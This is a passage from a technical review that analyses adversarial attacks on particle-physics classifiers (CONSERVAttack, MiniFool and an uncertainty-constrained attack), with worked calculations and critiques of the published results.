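The search is feasible only because the attack doesn't recompute the statistics for each candidate. With 50,000 events, 30 features and ten iterations, it makes up to 15 million choices, each from a list of candidates. Computing a correlation matrix from scratch takes on the order of $d^2 n$ operations, which is 45 million here.

Suppose the attack changes feature $j$ of event $a$ by $\Delta$. In the feature's histogram, the fraction of events in the old bin falls by $1/n$ and the fraction in the new bin rises by $1/n$. Since $D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2$ is a sum over bins, only two of its terms change, however many events there are.

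For the correlations, define

$$S_{jk} = \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)(x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad r_{jk} = \frac{S_{jk}}{\sqrt{S_{jj}\,S_{kk}}}$$

Marking the new values with a prime, the updates are

$$\bar{x}_j' = \bar{x}_j + \frac{\Delta}{n}$$

$$S_{jk}' = S_{jk} + \Delta\,(x_{ak} - \bar{x}_k)$$

$$S_{jj}' = S_{jj} + \Delta\,\big[(x_{aj} - \bar{x}_j) + (x_{aj}' - \bar{x}_j')\big]$$

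The mean of feature $j$ shifts too, but this does not affect $S_{jk}$ because the deviations of feature $k$ sum to zero. The update for $S_{jj}$ follows from expanding the squares. Only the correlations of feature $j$ with the $d - 1$ other features change. They occupy one row and one column of the matrix, so updating $\Delta_F$ takes on the order of $d$ operations, or about 30 instead of 45 million.

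Dataset A from the toy example has momenta of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and energies of 30, 50, 70 and 90. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 2,000 for each feature, and the products of the deviations also sum to 2,000, so the correlation is 1. Raising the energy of the second event from 50 to 70 is a change of $\Delta = 20$.

- The mean energy rises from 60 to $60 + 20/4 = 65$.
- The event's momentum is 10 below the mean, so the sum of products falls to $2{,}000 + 20 \times (-10) = 1{,}800$.
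- The energy was 10 below its old mean and is now 5 above its new one, so its sum of squares becomes $2{,}000 + 20 \times (-10 + 5) = 1{,}900$.
- The new correlation is $1{,}800/\sqrt{1{,}900 \times 2{,}000} \approx 0.923$.

A full recalculation gives the same result. Bechtle and colleagues call their update formulas exact, but as printed they give only $(n-1)/n$ of each change to the covariances and variances. In this example, the printed formulas would give a correlation of 0.943. With 50,000 events, the error is 0.002% of each change, which makes no practical difference.

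### Results on the Higgs and jet tasks

Bechtle and colleagues tested the attack on two classification tasks with simulated data. The first is to separate Higgs boson events from background, using the dataset from a 2014 Kaggle competition. The second is to tell top-quark jets from W-boson jets. Each jet is described by the momentum and two angles of each of its 30 leading particles. Three of these 90 quantities are constant after preprocessing, which leaves 87 features. The networks are simple by current standards, with four hidden layers of 300, 102, 12 and 6 nodes.

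For each task they trained the network ten times from different random starting weights and attacked each version with the same settings.

| | Higgs | Top-quark vs. W jets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 | 87 |
| Network parameters | 42,163 | 59,263 |
| Minimum change $p_{\min}$ | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Step size $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Iterations | 10 | 10 |
| Weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 4.0 and 1.0 | 6.5 and 1.0 |
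| Cap on $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ per change | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Cap on $\Delta_F$ per change | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| **Mean fooling ratio** | **0.89** | **0.675** |
| $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ | below 0.02 in all but one run | 0.045 on average |
| $\Delta_F$ | below 0.2 | 0.182 on average |

The Higgs result is the stronger of the two. The attack changed about nine in ten predictions, and in an example run even the feature with the largest $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ had a histogram close to the original.

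Bechtle and colleagues describe the behaviour on jets as similar, which seems generous, because the attack fooled the jet classifier less often and distorted the histograms more. By the approximation given earlier, a $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of 0.045 means that bins typically gain or lose about 13% of their content. In a comparison with an independent sample, with 50,000 events in each, this would add about 400 to the chi-square statistic for a single feature, or 20 standard deviations. With 5,000 events in each, it would still add two standard deviations. A physicist who only looks at plots might still accept some of these histograms, but a statistical test on a large sample would detect the distortion.

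The fooling ratio of 0.89 is also puzzling. The attack raises the loss with respect to the true labels. If the classifier already gets an event wrong, raising the loss only makes it more confident in the same wrong answer, so the prediction should rarely change. Under the published definition, which counts changed predictions among all events, the fooling ratio should then hardly exceed the classifier's original accuracy. Either the Higgs classifiers got about 89% or more of events right, or the count differs from the definition, for instance by leaving out events that were misclassified from the start. Bechtle and colleagues don't report the accuracy before or after the attack. Those figures would also have been useful because a drop in accuracy would rule out the harmless exchanges of rows described earlier.

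### A ring with two features

To show what the attack does to the data, Bechtle and colleagues built a toy dataset with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Signal events form a round cloud centred on the origin, and background events form a ring around it that slightly overlaps it. The two features are not linearly correlated in either class. The attack altered only background events, with 150 candidates for each value, and reached a fooling ratio of 0.354.

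Almost all the fooling events ended up in the middle of the ring, among the signal. Many of them came from parts of the ring near the coordinate axes, where the attack left visible gaps. This makes sense because the attack changes one feature at a time. An event on the horizontal axis has $x_2 \approx 0$, so it only needs a new value of $x_1$ to reach the centre, while an event on the diagonal needs new values of both.

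The attack clearly changed both histograms. Along either axis, a ring has many events near the two edges and few in the middle. Each event that moves to the centre adds to the middle of both histograms. After the attack, the dip in the middle was still there, but the peaks on either side were smaller.

Bechtle and colleagues blame the small number of features, and a calculation supports this. Suppose the ring is thin with radius $R$ and the classifier labels events within $R/2$ of the centre as signal. An event inside that circle must have $|x_1| < R/2$, and only a third of the ring's events do. An attack that preserves the histogram of $x_1$ exactly can therefore move at most a third of the background inside the circle. It can reach that limit while keeping the correlation at zero by pairing larger values of $|x_1|$ with smaller values of $|x_2|$ inside the circle and choosing the signs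 at random. In the published example, the ring has some thickness and the histograms did change, so it may be a coincidence that 0.354 is close to one third.

The limit is looser with more features. If the background forms a thin spherical shell in a large number of dimensions $d$ instead of a ring, and the classifier again labels events within half the radius as "signal", each feature is almost normally distributed with variance $R^2/d$. For an event within half the radius, the squared features average at most a quarter of this variance. The 64% of a normal distribution's values closest to zero have squares that average about a quarter of the variance, so an attack that preserves the histograms exactly could fool the classifier on up to about 64% of the background, instead of 33%.

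More features don't always make a classifier easier to fool. The jet task has almost three times as many features as the Higgs task but a lower fooling ratio, though the data and the attack settings also differ.

### Replacing Pearson correlation with distance correlation

In another version of the attack, $\Delta_F$ measures changes in a matrix of distance correlations, which also capture non-linear dependence. Bechtle and colleagues report that evaluating one candidate takes $O(d^2 n^2)$ time, because they recompute all distances between events for all pairs of features. They know of no update comparable to the one for Pearson correlation. They therefore used the small samples mentioned earlier, with 2,500 events for training and 1,000 for testing, and ran the experiment five times.

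*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (Huo and Székely, 2014) showed a much faster way to compute the distance correlation of two features. It takes $O(n \log n)$ steps because it sorts the values instead of storing all pairwise distances. On a laptop, the direct method ran out of memory at 4,096 events, while the faster one handled more than a million. Since a candidate changes only one feature, only the $d - 1$ pairs that include that feature need a new value.

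Their formula for the distance covariance also allows an exact update. The formula has three parts: the sum of the products of corresponding distances in the two features, the sum of the products of their row totals, and the product of their grand totals. Changing one event's value affects only the distances between that event and the others, so a program that stores the row totals can correct all three parts in $O(n)$ steps. Updating the distance variance of the changed feature also takes $O(n)$ steps. Checking one candidate then takes $O(dn)$ steps. For 2,500 events and 30 features, that is on the order of 75,000 steps instead of 5.6 billion. This is still far more than the 30 or so for Pearson correlation, but it would have allowed a considerably larger experiment.

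The distance-correlation attack fooled the classifier much less often than the full-size Pearson attack. To find out whether the measure or the small sample was responsible, Bechtle and colleagues ran the Pearson version on the same small number of events. It had fooling ratios well below the full-size attack's but substantially higher than the distance-correlation version's. The researchers conclude that both the small sample and the stricter measure make fooling harder.

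The evidence for the effect of sample size is fairly good. Each event has more influence on the statistics in a small dataset. By the estimate above, moving one value by one standard deviation can change $\Delta_F$ by about 0.0014 with 1,000 events, compared with 0.00003 with 50,000. The small Pearson run capped each change at 0.002, ten times the cap in the main Higgs experiment, but this still ruled out typical moves of more than 1.4 standard deviations, compared with seven in the main experiment. The fooling ratio fell even though the small run used 30 bins per feature instead of 200, which should have made the histograms easier to preserve.

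The effect of the measure is much less certain because the two small runs, the ones for the test events, had different settings.

| | Pearson correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Weight $\alpha$ | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Cap on $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ per change | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cap on $\Delta_F$ per change | 0.002 | 0.00015 |

The cap on $\Delta_F$ was 13 times lower in the distance-correlation run. The two caps apply to different kinds of correlation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if distance correlations respond to a single change about as strongly as Pearson correlations do, the lower cap would stop typical moves of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. That alone might explain much of the gap. To isolate the effect of the correlation measure, one would have to tune both versions to produce the same total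 $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and the same total change in, say, the distance correlations before comparing the fooling ratios.

### What the search may miss

CONSERVAttack is not guaranteed to find the highest possible fooling ratio for a given change in the statistics, and it probably doesn't. It sets one value at a time instead of optimizing changes to several features or events together. It also doesn't account for how much a candidate raises the loss, and in the published experiments it stops after ten iterations. Bechtle and colleagues expect better settings to produce stronger attacks that also preserve the statistics more precisely. The fooling ratio of 0.89 is therefore a lower bound on the highest possible ratio.

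They also did not compare CONSERVAttack with another optimiser under the same limits. An obvious choice would be PGD with $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$ added to its objective as penalties. Flek and colleagues did try two objectives for the uncertainty-constrained attack, with the same kinds of constraint on one task, and both did similar damage. That is mildly reassuring about their attack, but it is not evidence about CONSERVAttack, whose search works quite differently.

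An even simpler control would be to run CONSERVAttack with random signs instead of the gradient's signs. The attack can move events far enough that some predictions would change even without any information about the classifier. If random signs caused, say, half of the events to be misclassified, much of the result would be due to the distance moved rather than a weakness found by the gradient. Bechtle and colleagues don't report how far the values moved either.

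The attack can also produce events whose features are inconsistent with each other. Of the 30 Higgs features, 13 are quantities that physicists calculate from the other 17. One of them is the ratio of two particles' transverse momenta, which the dataset also lists. If the momenta are 40 and 32, the ratio is 1.25. CONSERVAttack treats all three as independent features, so it might raise the first momentum to 44 and lower the ratio to 1.2, even though 44/32 is 1.375. The histograms and the correlation matrix could still look normal, but dividing the two momenta would reveal the error. An attack could avoid this by altering only the 17 measured features and recalculating the rest, but it would have less freedom and quite possibly a lower fooling ratio.

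## Adding measurement uncertainty as a limit on each input

CONSERVAttack can change a jet's momentum from 50 to 80 GeV if changes to other events restore the histogram. A detector that measures momentum to within 2% would almost never be off by that much. MiniFool and the uncertainty-constrained attack rule out such changes by comparing each change with the feature's measurement error.

### MiniFool

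For each event, MiniFool looks for the altered input $x'$ with the lowest cost

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x'_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x') - g\big)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_i$ is the measurement error of feature $i$. The score $f(x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it originally predicted, and $g$ is the target score, usually 0. The weight $\beta$ is 1 by default.

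Suppose a classifier is 99% confident about an event. If the event is left unchanged, the cost function equals $0.99^2 = 0.98$. If changing every feature by half its measurement uncertainty lowers the score to 0.1, the cost function equals $0.5^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$, so MiniFool makes the change. If the same drop requires changing every feature by three times its uncertainty, the cost function equals $3^2 + 0.1^2 = 9.01$, so MiniFool leaves the event unchanged.

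With $\beta = 1$, the root-mean-square change can't exceed one error, because the objective is at most 1 when the event is left unchanged. A single feature can still change by much more. If one of 100 features changes by five errors and the others don't change, the first term is only 0.25.

To measure how robust a prediction is, Flek and colleagues multiply all measurement errors by a scale factor $s$ and repeat the search at different values of $s$. The second event above flips once $s$ exceeds about 3.05. For a confident prediction, the value of $s$ at which it flips is roughly the root-mean-square input change required to flip it, in units of the actual measurement errors.

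An event that doesn't flip isn't necessarily robust. MiniFool follows the gradient of its cost function, and a score very close to 1 barely responds to small changes in the inputs, so the search may stall even though a low-cost alteration would flip the event.

### Errors that move together

The sum in the cost function treats measurement errors as independent. For correlated errors, the MiniFool paper suggests replacing it with

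$$\Delta^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

where $\Delta = x' - x$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a change is given how the errors vary together.

Take two features whose errors have size 1 and correlation 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

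Raising both features by 1 gives a penalty of $0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives $3.8/0.19 = 20$. With independent errors, the penalty would be 2 for either change. Correlated errors like these arise when one miscalibration affects both readings, so that both come out too high or both too low.

The covariance of the errors is different from the covariance of the data. *TabAttackBench* uses a Mahalanobis distance based on the data to flag altered inputs that look like outliers. Suppose two jets recoil against each other, and their momenta each have a standard deviation of 50 GeV across events, with a correlation of 0.9. The detector measures each momentum independently, with an error of 2 GeV. Raising one momentum by 5 GeV and lowering the other by 5 GeV gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 0.2 under the covariance of the data, because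 events vary far more than that. Under the covariance of the errors, the squared distance is 12.5, and independent errors would produce a change at least that unusual in about one event in 500.

An attack that assumes independent measurement errors greatly underestimates the probability that inputs shift together, and such correlated errors matter in practice. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration tested several classifiers on simulated jets altered within the detector's known uncertainties. An error in the energy scale shifts all of a jet's energy deposits in the same direction, while an error in the energy resolution adds independent random noise to each. For both networks the paper examines in detail, the energy scale had the largest effect of all the calorimeter uncertainties at every jet momentum.

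### Tests on neutrinos and jets

IceCube, the neutrino observatory for which Flek and colleagues developed MiniFool, has 5,160 light sensors on 86 vertical cables in about a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. In 2024 the IceCube collaboration reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with 0.5 events expected from background. It selected them partly with a neural network that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. The network takes three images as input, one for each of the three cables closest to the interaction. Each image has 60 rows, one per sensor, and 500 columns, one per time step of 3.3 nanoseconds. Each pixel's value is the signal strength.

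Flek and colleagues assumed an error of 10% for every pixel with a signal and left empty pixels unchanged. At $s = 1$, one of the seven candidates flipped. The other six flipped only near $s = 10$, which corresponds to errors of about 100%, far too large to be realistic for this detector. In simulation, electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos typically flipped at $s \lesssim 1$, while genuine tau neutrinos needed much larger values.

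One suspicious event is consistent with the expected background, since an expectation of 0.5 background events gives at least one 39% of the time. The event could still be genuine. If one in ten genuine tau neutrinos also flipped at $s = 1$, about 0.65 of the 6.5 genuine events would flip, compared with at most 0.5 background events. The candidate would then be slightly more likely to be genuine than background.

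In one simulated example, MiniFool lowered the score of a misclassified electron neutrino from 0.99 to 0.14. The largest change to any pixel was 2.2 times its measurement error, which is not unusual among so many pixels. The combined p-value for all the changes was 1, meaning they were much smaller overall than ordinary measurement noise.

Random noise of that size would be very unlikely to have the same effect, because the attack sets the direction of change for every pixel. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial change to flip a prediction, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 2,000 non-empty pixels, the factor would be about 45. MiniFool's cost function tests whether the size of a change is plausible, but gives little information about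 how often measurement errors would produce that pattern.

The second physics test used DeepJet, a network that identifies jets from bottom quarks in data from CMS, another large detector at CERN. Flek and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background event. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. On a million jets, the AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at $s = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ and to 0.752 at $s = 1$.

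Flek and colleagues acknowledge that these values of $s$ have no physical meaning. They gave all of DeepJet's more than 600 inputs, including particle counts and yes-or-no flags, a nominal error of 1 because realistic errors were hard to determine. They also stopped the search after ten iterations. If the attack had flipped every prediction, the AUC would have dropped far below 0.5, so the result at $s = 1$ probably isn't the worst case.

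Flek and colleagues also ran a smaller, more informative test on the same network. They selected 200 jets that DeepJet had assigned to bottom quarks with at least 87% confidence, half of them wrongly, and this time let the search converge. On average, the wrong predictions flipped at smaller values of $s$ than the correct ones. The same pattern had appeared with handwritten digits, but the misclassified images there may have had lower scores. Since the jets all had high scores, the scan seems to provide information about a prediction's reliability beyond the score alone.

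### Limiting changes in the histograms too

MiniFool handles each event separately, so it could raise the same feature in every event. Raising an exponentially distributed momentum by 2% in every event, for example, would shift the mean by 3.2 standard errors in a comparison of two samples of 50,000 events each. Flek and colleagues addressed this weakness in their May 2026 study of the uncertainty-constrained attack.

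They argue that realistic errors should fluctuate around zero. That is true of random noise but not of an energy-scale error, which the ATLAS Collaboration models as a shift of all deposits in the same direction, either up or down. Ruling out one-sided shifts makes the attack harder to see in a histogram, but it also excludes an important kind of real error.

The attack expresses each change in units of the measurement error, $z_i = (x'_i - x_i)/\sigma_i$, and searches for altered data that maximise

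$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda_{\chi^2}\,\chi^2(x, x') - \lambda_{z}\,\langle z_i^2 \rangle$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The second term penalises differences between the original and altered histograms. It uses a smoothed count that spreads each value smoothly over nearby bins, because an ordinary count has no useful gradient. The third term is the average squared change over all features and events in a batch. Flek and colleagues call it a Gaussian prior because the logarithm of a Gaussian probability falls with the square of the distance from the mean. Both weights were 0.5 in the first two of their three tests.

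The attack climbs this objective with a variant of PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big[x^{t} + \alpha\, e^{-z^2/2} \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big)\Big]$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps every feature within three errors of its original value. The factor $e^{-z^2/2}$ shortens the steps for features that have already moved far. It is 1 for an unchanged feature, 0.61 at one error, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Both penalties are at their minimum on the original data, so their gradient is zero there. The first step is therefore the same as in FGSM, and the penalties affect the direction only from the second step on.

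Flek and colleagues say that the third term discourages one-sided shifts, but as printed it doesn't penalize them more than balanced ones, because changes of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ have the same average square. The formula leaves it to the histogram penalty to prevent them. Elsewhere they describe the penalty as also keeping the average change near zero, so the software may contain an additional term.

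The step size is also ambiguous. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.04$ and 20 steps for the first two tests, but no unit for $\alpha$. If the unit is the measurement error, a feature can move by at most 0.8 errors, well below the cap of three. If it is the feature's own unit, as the formula suggests, the first step for an angle of 1 with an error of 0.001 exceeds the cap, and the change is cut back to exactly three errors. Such changes would be far from Gaussian, though still too small to notice in a histogram.

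No term in the attack's objective preserves correlations. Flek and colleagues rely on keeping the changes small, which limits the effect on correlations but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two momenta are independent and both follow an exponential distribution. If an attack raises each by 2% when the other is above its mean and lowers it by 2% otherwise, it creates a correlation of about 0.03, which is almost five standard errors with 50,000 events in each sample. The published correlation matrices look nearly unchanged, so the attack apparently did nothing this systematic.

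Flek and colleagues also tried an alternative modelled on an attack by Carlini and Wagner. It minimises the size of the changes, the two penalties and a margin term

$$\max\big(\kappa - s\,\operatorname{logit} f(x'),\, 0\big)$$

The logit is the classifier's output before the final step converts it to a probability. The sign $s$ (unrelated to MiniFool's scale factor) is +1 for signal and −1 for background. The term reaches zero once the event is on the desired side of the boundary by a margin of at least $\kappa$, and then stops pushing the event further. The term works only if $s$ stands for the class that the attacker wants, which the paper doesn't specify. If $s$ stood for the true class, the term would favor correct classification. Using the logit avoids MiniFool's problem that scores near 1 barely change when the inputs change.

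### Three tests

The May 2026 study applied the attack to three tasks with simulated collisions: separating events with a pair of top quarks from events with a pair of W bosons, telling jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons, and deciding whether an event's missing transverse energy exceeds 60 GeV. Missing transverse energy is the imbalance in momentum left by particles that escape detection, such as neutrinos.

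| | Top-quark vs. W pairs | Quark vs. gluon jets | Missing energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Dense | Graph | Transformer |
| Parameters | about 7,000 | about 100,000 | about 400,000 |
| Inputs | 12 event-level features | 6 features for each of up to 50 tracks | 4 features per track |
| Simulated events or jets | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Assumed errors | 2% for transverse momentum, 0.1% for angles, 0.5% for impact parameters | the same | 4% for $p_x$ and $p_z$, 0.1% for $p_y$, 0.2% for the impact parameter |
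| Signal efficiency before the attack | 0.600 | 0.794 | 0.490 |
| **Loss of signal efficiency** | **0.020 ± 0.005** | **0.013 ± 0.003** | **0.011 ± 0.004** |
| AUC before the attack | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.668 |
| **Loss of AUC** | **0.027 ± 0.001** | **0.012 ± 0.003** | **0.010 ± 0.004** |

An impact parameter is the distance by which a particle's track misses the collision point. Signal efficiency is the share of signal events that the classifier accepts when it rejects a fixed share of background events. The attack changed 2–3% of predictions across the three tasks. A second network trained to tell altered events from the originals did no better than guessing. Training on a mixture of altered and original events largely removed the losses.

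Most of the events that changed class were already close to the decision boundary. Every classifier, even an ideal one, has such events because signal and background overlap. A fooling ratio of 2–3% therefore isn't by itself evidence of a flaw in the networks. Measurement errors could also push these events across the boundary, but they would do so in both directions, whereas the attack uses the true labels to push each event toward the wrong class.

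The paper doesn't include a control with random errors of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the errors and how much from the attack's choice of direction. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, random noise would have to be about 3.5 times as large as the smallest adversarial change to flip a prediction based on 12 features, and about 16 times as large for 250 features.

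The error models are simplified too. The attack treats every error as proportional to the feature's value, which is reasonable for momentum but not for an angle. A detector doesn't measure an angle of 3 radians thirty times less precisely than one of 0.1. In the missing-energy task, the attack uses a momentum error of 4% for a track along $x$ and 0.1% for an otherwise identical track along $y$. Flek and colleagues restricted $p_y$ to avoid distorting the momentum balance, but a real detector doesn't measure $p_y$ more precisely than $p_x$.

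One advantage of proportional errors is that the zeros filling unused track positions have an error of zero, so the attack can't move the spike they form in the histogram.

On the first task, the margin-based version reduced signal efficiency by 0.028 ± 0.005 and AUC by 0.020 ± 0.001. Flek and colleagues describe both results as consistent with those of the main attack. The efficiency results are consistent, but the AUC losses, 0.027 for the main attack and 0.020 for this version, differ by about five standard errors if the stated uncertainties are correct. Raising $\kappa$ makes more events fool the classifier but distorts individual features more visibly.

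### Were the simple cuts really robust?

For comparison, Flek and colleagues classified the same events with simple cuts, such as accepting an event only if its leading jet has a momentum above 60 GeV. They report that the attack has almost no effect on these classifiers and attribute this to the classifiers' simpler decision boundaries.

The comparison is unfair to the networks in one respect. The attack used each network's gradient to find changes that would fool that network, but nobody searched for changes that would fool the cuts. The results show that alterations designed for a network rarely transfer to the cuts, which is a much weaker claim than that the cuts are hard to fool.

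Even that claim holds clearly for only one task. The cuts can lose both signal efficiency and background rejection, whereas the networks' background rejection is fixed, so a fairer measure is the share of signal events accepted minus the share of background events accepted. This difference is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The next table shows it for the published results, with their uncertainties combined as if they were independent.

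| | Cuts before the attack | Loss | Network before the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark vs. W pairs | 0.270 | 0.000 ± 0.004 (0%) | 0.476 | 0.020 ± 0.005 (4%) |
| Quark vs. gluon jets | 0.062 | 0.015 ± 0.006 (24%) | 0.285 | 0.013 ± 0.003 (5%) |
| Missing energy | 0.152 | 0.007 ± 0.004 (5%) | 0.237 | 0.011 ± 0.004 (5%) |

On quark and gluon jets, the cuts lost about as much as the network in absolute terms and far more in proportion, although the uncertainty is large. The cuts were hardly better than guessing to begin with. One requires a measure of momentum dispersion to be below 2.5, but this measure cannot exceed 1 by definition, so the cut has no effect. Another accepts only jets wider than a certain value as quark jets, although quark jets tend to be narrower. On missing energy, the cuts and the network lost the same proportion.

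The cuts withstood the attack only on the first task, possibly because they require more than two jets. The paper lists no measurement error for the number of jets, so the attack presumably left it unchanged. In that case, only the two momentum thresholds could change an event's classification.

A direct attack on a threshold would be easy. Suppose the leading jet's momentum follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 GeV. If the measurement error is 2% and each change is capped at three errors, an attack could move any event between about 56.6 and 63.8 GeV across a threshold of 60 GeV. These events make up 4.3% of the total, or 1.4% if each change is limited to one error. By moving similar numbers of events up and down, the attack could keep the histogram almost the same. Some of these events would fail the other cuts anyway, but the remaining share could well be close to the networks'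 2–3%.

Simple models aren't generally harder to fool, either. *TabAttackBench* attacked four types of model directly, and logistic regression, the simplest of them, was the most vulnerable on datasets with only numerical features. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark's success rate also counts inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. On simulated Higgs events, for instance, logistic regression was 64% accurate before the attack, while a dense neural network was 72% accurate.

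### Why did the smallest network lose the most?

The dense network has the fewest parameters and had the largest losses. Flek and colleagues suggest that it depends heavily on a few dominant features, while the graph network and the transformer base their decisions on many tracks, so small changes to individual inputs have less effect.

The pattern is weak. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so a fairer comparison divides the loss by how far the original AUC exceeded 0.5. This gives 7.9% for the dense network, 5.9% for the graph network and 6.0% for the transformer, with uncertainties of about 0.3, 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points. Chance could plausibly produce differences this large. By the measure in the previous table, all three networks lost between 4% and 5%. The tasks, features, sample sizes and some of the assumed errors also differ, so even a clear ranking wouldn't show that the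 type of network was responsible.

Dilution also works better against random errors than against an attack. If a classifier averages 100 features with independent errors, the error of the average is a tenth of each feature's error. But if an attack moves all 100 features by the same amount in the harmful direction, as FGSM does, the average moves by that amount too.

The ATLAS study is a better test in some ways because it used the same task and dataset for all its networks. The most accurate networks generally had the largest uncertainties. The exception was ResNet 50, an image-recognition network, which had large uncertainties despite poor accuracy. ParticleNet, a graph network of the same general type as the quark-gluon classifier, was the most accurate and much more sensitive than the Energy Flow Network, which gives less weight to particles with low momentum. Size doesn't explain the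 difference, since ParticleNet has about 765,000 parameters and the Energy Flow Network about 959,000. This is consistent with Flek and colleagues' view that the number of parameters isn't decisive, but ParticleNet's sensitivity is evidence against the idea that combining many low-level inputs makes a network robust.

Most of the uncertainty in that study came from the theory behind the simulation, which the attack doesn't model. However, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) notes that detector uncertainties were also generally larger for ParticleNet. Part of the gap may come from how the ATLAS Collaboration measured it. At the chosen setting, ParticleNet lets through 0.64% of background jets and the Energy Flow Network lets through 4.2%, so the same absolute change is 6.5 times as large in relative terms for ParticleNet.

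Nachman and Shimmin's demon also did more damage to a network with about 200 low-level features than to one with four physically motivated features. Testing the explanation properly would require training different types of networks on the same inputs and attacking them under the same error model.

### Comparing 2–3% with 89%

Without a limit on each input, CONSERVAttack and RDSA reached far higher fooling ratios, although those for RDSA count only initially correct events.

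Bechtle and colleagues also ran a version of CONSERVAttack that reflects how physicists validate a simulation. They split the Higgs data at a threshold in a reconstructed mass, the feature that best separates signal from background on its own. The attack had to preserve the histograms and correlations below the threshold, in the control region, but could change events above it, in the signal region, without restriction. It fooled the classifier on nearly all events in the signal region and noticeably fewer in the control region, or almost 80% overall. In the control region, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ was about 0.05 and $\Delta_F$ about 0.09.

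| Attack and task | Features | Network parameters | Limit on each input | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSERVAttack, Higgs | 30 | 42,163 | None | 89% |
| CONSERVAttack, Higgs, statistics preserved only in the control region | 30 | 42,163 | None | almost 80% |
| CONSERVAttack, top-quark vs. W jets | 87 | 59,263 | None | 67.5% |
| Uncertainty-constrained, three tasks | 12 per event, or 4–6 per track | about 7,000 to 400,000 | Three measurement errors | 2–3% |

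A lower fooling ratio is expected when each input is limited, so it doesn't by itself show that realistic measurement errors remove nearly all of the vulnerability. For a given network and dataset, adding the limit can only shrink the admissible set, so the highest possible fooling ratio can't increase. A limit of a few per cent per feature also rules out the long moves that CONSERVAttack can make.

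Its size is much less certain, because nearly everything else differs as well:

- **Tasks.** CONSERVAttack's jet task classifies single jets, while the similar-sounding task in the May 2026 study classifies whole events. None of the tasks appears in both studies.
- **Data.** Bechtle and colleagues used a public Higgs dataset and simulated jets from CMS. Flek and colleagues generated their own events with a fast, simplified detector simulation.
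- **Networks.** The architectures and numbers of features differ, and so does the share of events near the decision boundary, which largely determines how many predictions a small change can flip.
- **Search.** Only the uncertainty-constrained attack weighs the classifier's loss against its penalties, so a different weighting could change its fooling ratio.
- **Preserved statistics.** CONSERVAttack explicitly limits changes in the correlations, while the uncertainty-constrained attack doesn't. The May 2026 study also doesn't report $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ or $\Delta_F$, so it is unclear which attack preserves the dataset better.

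The effect of this limit could be measured by attacking the same trained network on the same dataset twice, first with CONSERVAttack as published and then with each input allowed to change by at most three times its measurement error. Repeating the test with looser and tighter limits would show how quickly the fooling ratio falls as the allowed changes become more realistic.

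## Preserving dependencies with rules and learned models of the data

In fraud, credit and network security, a person or a simple program can often check records individually. If a loan's monthly payment doesn't match its amount, interest rate and term, the application is invalid, even if the dataset as a whole looks normal. Attacks in these fields therefore follow rules for each record. Some features, such as date of birth, can't change. Others must stay within a range, be whole numbers or belong to a list of categories. The hardest rules to satisfy link several features of one record, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts.

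*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that present 61 attacks. Judging by titles and abstracts, 23 of the papers address feasibility, meaning that altered records obey the rules of their domain. Only one addresses plausibility, meaning that the records also look realistic to someone who knows the data. Attacks that limit changes to the data distribution are older than the particle-physics attacks. The review includes one from 2022, by Ju and colleagues, that limits the change using the Kullback-Leibler divergence and also controls skewness and kurtosis, which describe a distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails.

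### Rules as penalties

A gradient attack can't follow a rule that is either true or false, because such a rule has no useful gradient. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) converts each rule into a penalty that is 0 when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
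|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a \leq b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ |
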